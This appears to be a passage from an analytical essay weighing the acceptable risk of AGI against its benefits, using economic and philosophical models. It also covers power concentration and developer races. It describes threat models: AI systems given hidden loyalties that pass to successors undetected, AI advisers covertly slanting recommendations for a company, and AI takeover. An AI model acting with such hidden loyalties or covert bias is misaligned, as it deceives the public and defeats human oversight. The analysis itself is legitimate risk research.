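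Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI takeover that is certain to end in extinction, but only after a period of rapid growth. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years later for γ = 1.5, or 42 years later for γ = 1. With a 0.2% discount rate, the minimum delay rises to about 3,600 years for γ = 1.5 and 270 years for γ = 1. Few people would openly accept the extinction of their great-great-grandchildren in return for faster growth, which makes a 3% discount rate harder to defend.

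### Answers to humanity's greatest questions

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, gave curiosity and wonder as a central part of his reason for wanting language models to continue. He expected that an AI clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove deep theorems. It might settle the Riemann hypothesis, find the true quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness. He would not want these answers if everyone died immediately afterwards, but to get them he would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to perhaps 2%, a limit he called his "Faust parameter".

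This number is based on how much one scientist wants to know, not on a model, and someone less curious might accept no risk at all. The value of getting answers from AGI also changes as weaker systems answer some of the questions, so a Faust parameter stated today should cover only the questions that safer systems are likely to leave unanswered.

One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 30%, so by Aaronson's own standard he should want to stop. Aaronson put the chance at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in saving humanity. His support for going ahead "with extreme caution" therefore rests both on curiosity and on the chance that AI might protect humanity from other disasters.

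Aaronson had also warned against repeating the mistake of anti-nuclear campaigners, who he thought had left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed about nuclear power in his reply, *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, but argued that AI is a different kind of bet.

He asks the reader to imagine starting with $1,000 and betting once a day, double or nothing, on a coin flip that they can call correctly 75% of the time. Staking everything each day gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five days. But by then there is a 76% chance of having lost it all, and the average comes entirely from the cases where every bet won. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets, a bettor whose chance of winning is p stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money, which is half in this example.

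Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, which society should take whenever it could recover from losing, as it did from leaded petrol and thalidomide. But betting on a technology that could destroy the world risks everything, however good the odds. If society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, some people die in accidents and the rest live in abundance. If it tries ten like AI with the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

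This argument depends mostly on repetition. Someone who accepts a 2% risk once has a 98% chance of survival, but someone who accepts it 34 times has only about a 50% chance. How much risk to accept in one gamble therefore depends on how many more are coming. The argument is much weaker than the coin-flip example makes it seem if AGI is a single launch after which the danger is over. But if each new generation of AI is a fresh gamble, a limit that seems modest for one generation is far too high.

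Someone with γ = 1 who cared only about money would also follow the Kelly rule, yet Jones finds that people with γ = 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The results differ because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly gambler never stakes everything, whatever the odds. Jones's constant makes extinction a loss of 6 points, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Alexander takes a middle position. He accepts tiny risks of global disaster, such as the one he imagines for the first vaccination, and he thinks a world that never tries to build AI would be "pretty depressing", but he doesn't say how much risk would be too much.

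### People who do not exist yet

On the impersonal view, the largest potential benefit is the number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

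Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor getting advanced technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years (1% of a billion). On the same scale, launching AGI ten years earlier is worth only a one-in-100-million increase in the risk of extinction.

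That limit applies only to the choice between launching sooner and launching later. If humanity could never settle space without AGI, giving up AGI forever would waste nearly as much as extinction, and a large risk could be worth taking. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life could achieve. The impersonal view therefore supports being very patient about launching AGI, but not banning it permanently.

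The same paper noted that a person-affecting view gives more weight to speed, since people alive today can benefit only if they live long enough. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence develops the argument from that view.

Patience has a cost even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone during the wait. Suppose that other dangers have a chance h of causing extinction each year, that safety work reduces the risk of the launch at a rate r, and that a successful launch removes the other dangers for good. Waiting another year lowers the launch risk but exposes humanity to h once more. The chance of survival is highest if the launch comes when its risk has fallen to

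h/(h + r).

This is the rule for p* from Bostrom's 2026 model, with human extinction replacing one person's death and no danger after a success. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and h is 0.1%, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 1%.

A selfish actor replaces h with a higher number. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war should, for its own sake, launch once the risk falls to about 9%. It can agree with everyone else about the danger and still want to launch much earlier. This gap can even make publishing safety research harmful. If a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, an impartial actor will use it and keep waiting, but the selfish government will launch immediately.

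Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether growth and survival usually conflict. In their simplest model, the danger each year depends on how advanced technology is. Some stages are especially dangerous, such as when people can engineer diseases but can't yet defend against them. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each stage, so it lowers the total risk. If no later stage is ever safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. They add that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety, so the danger may first rise and then fall as technology advances.

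The argument applies poorly to the launch of AGI. It works best for dangers that last as long as a stage of technology does, whereas Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of launch. Reaching that moment sooner doesn't make it safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on risks of this kind. Their basic result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't cover a company that speeds up AI without speeding up the means of controlling it.

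### Successors that are not human

Bostrom's largest 2003 estimate includes simulated people, and his definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. If AI systems could have lives as valuable as ours, a universe full of them might not be a waste. Some people would welcome such successors. The best known is Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI systems by reward. Dan Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, calls a "worthy successor" the purpose of AGI in one of his essays. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that if humanity were losing a war against a superintelligent AI, he didn't yet know which side he would be on, and would at least like to hear the AI's side of the story.

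This attitude can change the acceptable risk completely. Let a good future with AGI be worth 1, a future without AGI be worth b, and a future in which AI systems replace humanity be worth s. If x is the chance of replacement, launching is better when

x < (1 − b)/(1 − s).

Suppose b is 0.95, so that people would do nearly as well without AGI. Someone who sees no value in a world of machines (s = 0) accepts up to a 5% risk of human extinction. If they think such a world would be half as good as the best human future, they accept up to 10%. If they think it would be more than 95% as good, they accept any risk, because they would consider even replacement by machines better than going without AGI.

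The main question is therefore whether an AI that displaced humanity would have a life worth caring about. Even someone happy for wise and joyful machines to replace us should object to being replaced by machines that feel nothing, and nobody knows how to tell which kind a given project would produce. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should average their values of s, which brings even an enthusiast back to s = 0.5 and a limit of 10%.

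Many people would also refuse to treat this as an impartial comparison. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons for prolonging the human species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually. A parent who wants grandchildren may agree that machines could be happier than people and still regard their own family's replacement as a total loss, which makes s zero for that parent.

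### When aversion to risk favours extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) argues that someone who cares about future people and dislikes risk may have reason to prefer extinction. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priority is to make the long-term future exist and go well. Pettigrew accepts their values for the sake of argument but rejects the rule that one must maximise expected utility.

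He imagines a donor who can do nothing, support a Happy Future Fund that slightly lowers the chance of extinction, or support a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount. In the best future, ten billion people live in great happiness for a billion years, which he values at 10^19 units. In the worst, they live in unremitting pain for just as long, which he values at −10^19. He gives the happy future a chance of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one a chance of 1 in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future worth 10^11. Lowering the chance of extinction makes every other future proportionally more likely, including the miserable one. Because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, supporting the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected utility.

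Pettigrew points out that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. Most of us would allow someone to take 30 units of a good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, even though the gamble is worth more on average. Risk-weighted expected utility, a standard theory, can represent this caution by replacing the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with p^k, where k is above 1 for a cautious person. With k = 1.5, the happy future is weighted as if its chance were 1 in 32 million, and the miserable future as if its chance were about 1 in 7 million. The possible misery then outweighs the possible happiness, so the Quiet End Foundation becomes the best choice.

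With Pettigrew's numbers, extinction becomes the preferred option once k, the measure of risk aversion, exceeds about 1.4. Anyone who prefers the certain 30 units in his example has a k above 1.7, so ordinary caution is enough to reach his conclusion. The probability of the miserable future matters more. If it were a hundred times lower than he assumes, no one with an ordinary degree of caution would favour extinction.

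Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' values or their ethics, and he takes no side. A critic could also dispute the step from personal caution to moral duty. Pettigrew suggests that a choice affecting a whole population should reflect that population's attitudes to risk, which are mostly cautious, but it isn't obvious that a decision-maker has to adopt other people's attitudes. Choices that shape the distant future also affect who will be born, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution could settle the matter.

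Pettigrew does not discuss AGI, but his argument shows that dislike of risk lowers the acceptable chance of extinction only if extinction is the worst possible outcome. In his example of a miserable future, a small oligarchy enslaves most people. Someone who fears such a future more than extinction will want to know whether building AGI makes it more or less likely.

### The thresholds side by side

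| Good | View | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | Jones, γ = 1.01 | 35% |
| 10% growth | Jones, γ = 2 or 3 | 4.9% or 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths | Jones, γ = 2 or 3 | 29% or 26.5% |
| 30% growth | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 or 1.5 | 45% or 0.28% |
| Answers to the greatest questions | Aaronson | perhaps 2% |
| Settling space ten years sooner | Impersonal, after Bostrom | 1 in 100 million |
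| Humanity's survival, with other dangers of 0.1% a year | Impartial | about 1% |
| One's own survival, with other dangers of 1% a year | Selfish | about 9% |

Jones's figures are comparable with one another, since all of them come from comparing a single risk of extinction with never using AI. The 45% from Growiec and Prettner is roughly comparable with them, but their 0.28% is not, because it rests on a very different value of life. The last three rows concern when to launch, so their figures are low partly because waiting doesn't forfeit the benefits. Aaronson's 2% comes from introspection, not a model, so its closeness to Jones's 1.9% is a coincidence.

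## How bad it would be for a few people to control AGI

Bostrom, Jones and others calculate their thresholds by weighing the benefits of AGI against death. But AGI could work as intended and still turn out badly for almost everyone, if the people in charge of it used it to rule the rest. In the basic inequality, D is how bad this outcome would be, and Ana and Ben both simply set it at 10. To choose a better number, they would need some idea of who would be in control, how those people would treat them and how long their rule would last.

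### Rulers who need nobody

Even brutal dictators have depended on other people. They have needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, officials to collect taxes, and engineers to keep the power stations running, and a regime falls if enough of these people refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer depend on them if obedient AI could perform the key functions of the state. Strikes and uprisings would also lose most of their force, because the regime would no longer need the work that people were refusing to do.

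The same change would let small groups do work that now takes huge numbers of people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Any of those people could object, leak or resign. Factories also shifted power, from landowners to industrialists, but the industrialists still needed workers. Governments have needed them too, because healthy and educated citizens pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if it still held elections.

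*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, sets out three main risk factors. A head of state or a chief executive could insist on AI systems that obey them rather than the law. Someone inside a company could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they seem to work normally but secretly serve that person. And a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, which would let them plan and act faster than anyone trying to stop them. Hidden loyalties are especially worrying if AI systems help build their successors, because the systems could pass the loyalties on and outsiders' weaker systems might not detect them.

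Economic growth could concentrate power without a coup. If output doubles every four years, a country one year ahead of the others stays about 19% richer than they are. If growth speeds up until output doubles every six months, the same one-year lead makes it about four times as rich. The leader could then use even a temporary advantage to file patents on a huge scale or shape international rules in its favour.

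Power could also shift to a few people without anyone noticing. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI that supplies an American government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, these systems slant thousands of small recommendations in Apex's favour. Citizens get advice from related systems, which tell them there is little to worry about. Apex's executives never need to take over the council openly, although they could.

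### Why power might stay dispersed

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a few people could use AGI to take power. A single developer can dominate only by getting far ahead, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. If automating AI research speeds it up only modestly, rivals will keep catching up, and competition will give the public access to systems nearly as good as the best. Those who hold power now, including voters, judges, journalists and rival companies, would also resist losing it, and mature democracies almost never have coups. But that record comes from countries with human armies, so it is weaker evidence about armies of machines.

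Slow adoption would also help. Armies may be wary of handing weapons to AI systems they don't trust, and the same distrust should put off anyone planning a coup, since the AI might turn on them. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to check it. That risk would deter sensible plotters, but less sensible ones would expose everyone to both a coup and an AI takeover.

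*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone isn't a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This is a fair demand. One serious answer is that soldiers, officials and workers would lose their leverage, but this holds only if AI replaces most of them. A world with only a few human overseers left would be much more dangerous than one in which AI still needed a large staff.

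*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let other software use a model. That figure doesn't measure political power, and the three companies compete with one another. Still, power can be spread across a few companies and remain out of reach for most of the world. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the global south as "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north.

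These arguments are all about c, the probability of concentrated control. Someone whose D is large enough could accept them all and still refuse to help build AGI.

### The parts of D

Suppose that in health, wealth and safety, each year under the controller is better than a year without AGI by W. Suppose also that having no say costs A a year, and that the arrangement lasts T years before life returns to the baseline. Then

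D = T × (A − W).

If W is larger than A, D is negative, meaning that living under the controller is better than going without AGI. If the controller makes people's lives worse, W is negative and every extra year adds to the harm.

How bad it would be for a few people to control AGI depends mostly on their character. 80,000 Hours expects that people willing to seize power will often have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers will be tempted to ignore other people's interests once nobody can punish them for it. The Khmer Rouge, with unchecked power over Cambodia, murdered a quarter of its people in four years. But rulers often repress people because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to. In an economy a hundred times the size of today's, a ruler could also keep everyone at today's average standard of living by giving away 1% of output.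 A ruler who still neglected billions of people would probably do so out of indifference or spite.

T could be extremely long. Human dictators grow old and die, and foreign enemies sometimes remove them. An AI-run government could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, and if it governed the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average, and one with a 0.1% chance lasts 1,000 years, so D is 50 times as large even if each year is no worse.

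Permanence also matters to people who care about the far future, even under a mild ruler. 80,000 Hours asks the reader to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A ruler who is kind to everyone alive could make a similar error permanent, and with fewer people free to disagree or experiment, nobody might ever discover it. The loss would be the difference in value between a decent future and a much better one, which is G + D in the inequality. Each percentage point added to the chance of such a ruler lowers the expected value of going ahead by 1% of G + D, so people who care about the far future would accept less risk of extinction, even when D is small.

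### Whether a kind master does any harm

Someone who cares only about welfare sets A at zero, so a kind controller leaves them no worse off than the baseline. If success brings a very long life, even an unpleasant controller may leave them no worse off, though most people would want to know more about the controller before agreeing. In Bostrom's simple model, people have 40 years left without AGI and 1,400 after a success. A controller who gave everyone the life-extending medicine would give them more total welfare than the baseline as long as each year was at least 3% as good as a year is now.

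The best-known account of what the welfare view leaves out comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses the example of slaves whose master treats them well and mostly leaves them alone. Republicans say these slaves are unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, whatever he actually does. They reject the view that freedom is just the absence of interference, because it has the absurd implication that these slaves are fairly free, and that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at keeping the master in a good mood.

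The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop this view, calls the condition domination. For him, freedom means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other", as he writes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). His example in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The worker can say what they like, but only with the employer's permission. Prospect's *Book review* describes another of his examples, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband has enormous power over her even though he denies her nothing.

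Pettit thinks people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power to interfere. This doesn't require perfect equality, because rich and poor citizens can pass the test if laws and social norms restrain the rich. No one under an unchecked controller of AGI could pass it, however well they lived.

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that A adds anything to the calculation. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that claims about domination are really claims about how secure people are against interference. If they are right, the problem with a kind master is that he might stop being kind. Ana would already have counted that risk when she estimated how likely the controller was to become neglectful or cruel, so adding A would count the same harm twice. Pettit replies that a very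 kind master is still a master, even if his slaves are fairly secure. Ana can find her own A by imagining a ruler who is certain to stay kind. If she would still give up something to avoid living under that ruler, her A is above zero.

Two philosophers have a similar disagreement about rule by a friendly superintelligence. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people under such a system would be its pets, because it could harm them if it ever wanted to. He writes that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would require people to hope that God doesn't exist, since an all-powerful God could also interfere with anyone at will. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God has to reject part of Sparrow's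 argument.

Luck's comparison shows that many people wouldn't mind domination by a being they were certain was good. But it does little to defend a human controller, because a company's founder or a president, unlike a perfectly good God, might turn cruel. The comparison also may not persuade a committed republican, who could accept the conclusion about God.

Republicans don't say how much welfare a person should give up to avoid domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats freedom and well-being as separate, and notes that most people would not want to live under non-arbitrary rules that controlled every detail of their lives. So a republican need not set A so high that nothing could outweigh it, though some will.

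### Compared with extinction and AI takeover

The Cold War slogan "Better red than dead", which appears in an email from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, means that D is smaller than L. This seems right for most kinds of rule. People under a neglectful dictator still have lives, friends and some chance that things will change. In a forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected to comparing a murderous dictatorship to extinction, because the world can recover as long as some people are alive.

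The life-extending technology that makes success with AGI so valuable could also make rule by a few people much worse than death. By Bostrom's figures, the average person would lose 40 years of life if humanity went extinct. Suppose instead that a cruel ruler kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. Each person would lose the 40 good years and suffer 1,400 terrible ones, for a total loss of 1,440 years, or 36 times the loss from extinction. This outcome may be very unlikely, but a 1% chance of it would be as bad as a 36% chance of extinction.

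It is harder to judge whether a human dictator would be better than a rogue AI. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson published by Forethought, starts from the observation that people fall well short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas AI developers try to reward their systems only for behaving well and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than most people.

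But the average human and the average AI aren't the ones who take over. Suppose we could score moral character, people averaged 0 and AI systems 1, and only those below −2 would seize power. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for people and 3 for AI, the people who seize power average about −2.4 and the AI systems that do average about −3.6. The AI systems are better on average but worse when they take over, because their scores vary more. Their spread is wider because nobody knows much about their values, and some might be terrible. If people's scores varied as widely, the people who seize power would average about −3.8, slightly worse than the AI systems.

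The numbers are invented, but Davidson makes the same argument with a graph, then gives reasons to doubt that it is conclusive. He argues that whether an AI seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts human control. An AI could reject that control and still have decent goals, so a takeover is only moderate evidence that its values are bad. People who grab power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and they may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who took advice from AI could avoid them too. He tentatively leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

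Davidson raises a serious problem for this conclusion, which is that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than kindness. Systems with those drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought this likely, since neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. The commenter also argued that an AI takeover was far more likely than a human one to end in extinction, which almost no competent human wants. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test that claim, because past conquerors needed followers. A Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine, the second commenter argued, might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

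Much then depends on whether a dictator would still want other people around. The first commenter thought so, because most human desires beyond the physical involve other people, even if only the desire to make them cower. The second expected AI companions to be just as satisfying, and found a desire to make people cower hardly reassuring anyway. This seems hard to settle in advance. For someone who mainly fears extinction, the first commenter's argument is stronger and human rule looks safer, but Davidson's argument is a strong one if the main fear is deliberate cruelty.

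The kind of wrong matters as well as the amount of harm. According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, or ranking below another person, and that only individual human beings can subordinate each other. Taken literally, this means people would have a complaint against a human dictator that they wouldn't have against an AI. Kolodny also thinks subordination requires the people involved to be aware of it, so the citizens in the story about Apex AI might not count as subordinated until they found out. On Pettit's account, people can be dominated without knowing it.

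The comparison has a practical use for people deciding whether to work on AI safety at these companies, because making AI obey its operators may also make it obey a dictator. Suppose AI takeover costs 20 and shared success is worth 10. Preventing a takeover leads to rule by one person with probability h, and to shared success otherwise. The gain is

20 + 10(1 − h) − hD.

This is positive for every h if D is 10, but only for h below 15% if D is 190. Someone who expects a cruel dictator to end up with obedient AI should therefore worry at least as much about who gives the AI orders as about whether it follows them.

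### Three possible controllers

In Ana's figures, success is worth 10 points and extinction is a loss of 20. A controller might keep power but share the medicine and the wealth, which would leave people 4 points better off than without AGI, so D is −4. A second could neglect other people while their work loses its value, which makes D 10. A third could be cruel for a very long time, which makes D 190. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of concentrated control when there is no risk of extinction. The last two columns add 6 points to D for someone who thinks being at another person's mercy is bad in itself.

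| Controller | D, welfare only | Highest acceptable c | D, adding 6 for domination | Highest acceptable c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | −4 | any | 2 | 83% |
| Neglects others | 10 | 50% | 16 | 38% |
| Cruel | 190 | 5% | 196 | 4.9% |

For the controller who shares, the formula gives 10/(10 − 4), or 167%. This is above 100%, so Ana would accept any chance of this controller, because she prefers both shared success and sharing under a ruler to the baseline. If she cares only about welfare and is sure that anyone who took control would share, the risk of concentrated control gives her no reason to refuse AGI. With a 10% risk of extinction, she still accepts any chance of this controller, but at most a 35% chance of the neglectful one or a 3.5% chance of the cruel one.

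Concentrated control can still change Ana's decision when extinction is possible, because it makes success worth less. She would accept a risk of extinction of up to 10/30, or 33%, if survival guaranteed shared success, but only up to 4/24, or 17%, if it guaranteed life under the ruler who shares.

The disagreement between the welfare view and the republican view matters only when the controller is decent. Adding 6 points for domination turns rule by the sharer from a benefit into a harm, but it hardly changes the threshold for the cruel ruler.

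### Promises made before gaining power

Ana's readiness to accept a ruler who shares depends on knowing that the ruler would share. A chance of just over 2% that the ruler would turn out to be cruel would raise D above zero on welfare alone. If she gives a candidate a 90% chance of sharing, an 8% chance of neglecting people and a 2% chance of being cruel, her D is 1 and she accepts up to a 91% chance of concentrated control. A colleague with the same values who puts those chances at 50%, 40% and 10% gets a D of 21 and accepts only up to a 32% chance. The two disagree about the candidate's character, although they would seem to disagree about how bad concentrated power is.

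A promise to share does little to resolve this. Suppose that half of the people who might gain control would share, and that all of them promise to. If 90% of the others make the same promise, a candidate's promise raises the chance that they would share from 50% to only 53%. A promise is easy to make, and once its maker controls AGI, no court or army can enforce it. OpenAI's founders faced a version of this problem in 2017, when Elon Musk proposed terms that would give him initial control and said that this control would be temporary.

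Even a sincere ruler may change their mind or be replaced by someone worse. If the chance of this is 1% a year, good rule has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 2,000. An AI government that permanently enforced the ruler's original wishes would remove much of this risk, but it would make any mistake in those wishes permanent.

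People's actions while others can still stop them are better evidence. An insincere founder would be less willing to give up a veto, submit to outside auditors or let rivals and legislators use the same systems, because each means losing something. 80,000 Hours recommends several measures of this kind, including audits for hidden loyalties and protection for whistleblowers, but warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. So Ana should put more weight on safeguards that the controller can't remove alone. For a republican, only these help, because people protected by a promise the ruler can take back still depend on the ruler's permission.

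## How rivals change the risk a developer accepts

Ben would refuse to help build AGI if the alternative were a world without it. But if he expects somebody else to build it whatever he does, he can't choose that world and has to compare one builder with another. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes this reasoning as the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" and that this would be worse, and then disputes its logic. "They" may be a competing company but are most often China.

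### Comparing two builders

With its terms grouped by risk, the basic inequality makes an AGI project worth G − c(G + D) − x(G + L) relative to a world without AGI. Write c₁ and x₁ for the risks of one's own project and c₂ and x₂ for the rival's. If one of the two is certain to build AGI, one's own project is the better choice when

(c₂ − c₁)(G + D) + (x₂ − x₁)(G + L) > 0.

Only the differences between the projects matter. If two projects are equally likely to lead to concentrated control, one with a 60% chance of killing everyone is better than one with a 61% chance.

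Suppose Ben thinks that if the leading company builds AGI, there is a 20% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of concentrated control. With his values (G = 2, D = 10, L = 20), the expected value is 2 − 2.4 − 4.4 = −4.8. A more careful group, which can't start without him, would run a 10% risk of extinction and a 15% risk of concentrated control, for an expected value of −2. If the new group has an even chance of building AGI first, founding it raises the overall expected value from −4.8 to −3.4. Ben therefore has a reason to join, even though the group's own AGI would have a negative expected value.

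The answer can change if a second project makes both of them hurry. Each percentage point of extinction risk lowers Ben's expected value by 0.22, so his gain of 1.4 disappears once competition adds more than about 6.4 points to both projects' risk. If it adds 8 points, joining leaves him with about −5.2, so he should stay out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect competition to add some risk. If new systems arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research before the next one replaces it.

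Ben also needs to be fairly sure that the leader would carry on without him. Suppose a race is certain if his group joins, but the leader would build AGI with probability q if his group stays out. Staying out is then worth −4.8q, and joining is better only if q is above 71%.

### What competition does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is larger, winning depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

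For each team, its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

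s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. This table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping µ at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
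| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

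Enmity is a valuation, not a forecast. If a team expects a rival's win to bring concentrated control, the values in the basic inequality give

e = (G + D)/(G + L).

Ben's enmity is 12/22, or 0.55, and Ana's is 20/30, or 0.67. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities, a race between two teams with Ben's values carries an 8% risk of disaster, compared with 25% for two teams with Ana's. If both teams think the other's rule would be as bad as extinction, the risk is 50%. Ana's team cuts more safety than Ben's, even though both set D at 10, because she values success more and so loses more when a rival gets it. If she came to believe that the rival would share the benefits (D = −4), her enmity would fall to 0.2, and two teams like hers would cut no safety. This can happen without anyone changing their estimate of the technical danger, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend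 building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

"Racing to the Precipice" leaves out teams with an enmity above 1, which would rather see a disaster than a rival's win. Someone who expects the rival to rule cruelly could easily have that preference.

### Whether the danger can stop the race

The teams in this model don't have the option to stop. People who say that stopping is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

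Whether rivals race or pause depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause, which is safe but makes them more likely to lose. A state's own safe win is worth 1 to it, and a catastrophe is worth −C. In the harshest version, a rival's safe win is worth 0. For that version, the paper's formulas imply that if the states are evenly matched and uncertainty is low, both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

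The 2013 model already allows for a catastrophe far worse than losing, although Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as an advance on it. When the winner takes everything, C equals 1/e − 1, where e is enmity. A C of 1.6 therefore corresponds to an enmity of 0.39, so states with Ana's values and states with Ben's would both race. The later model also makes favorable assumptions about pausing, since a mutual pause removes all the risk and still ends with somebody's safe superintelligence.

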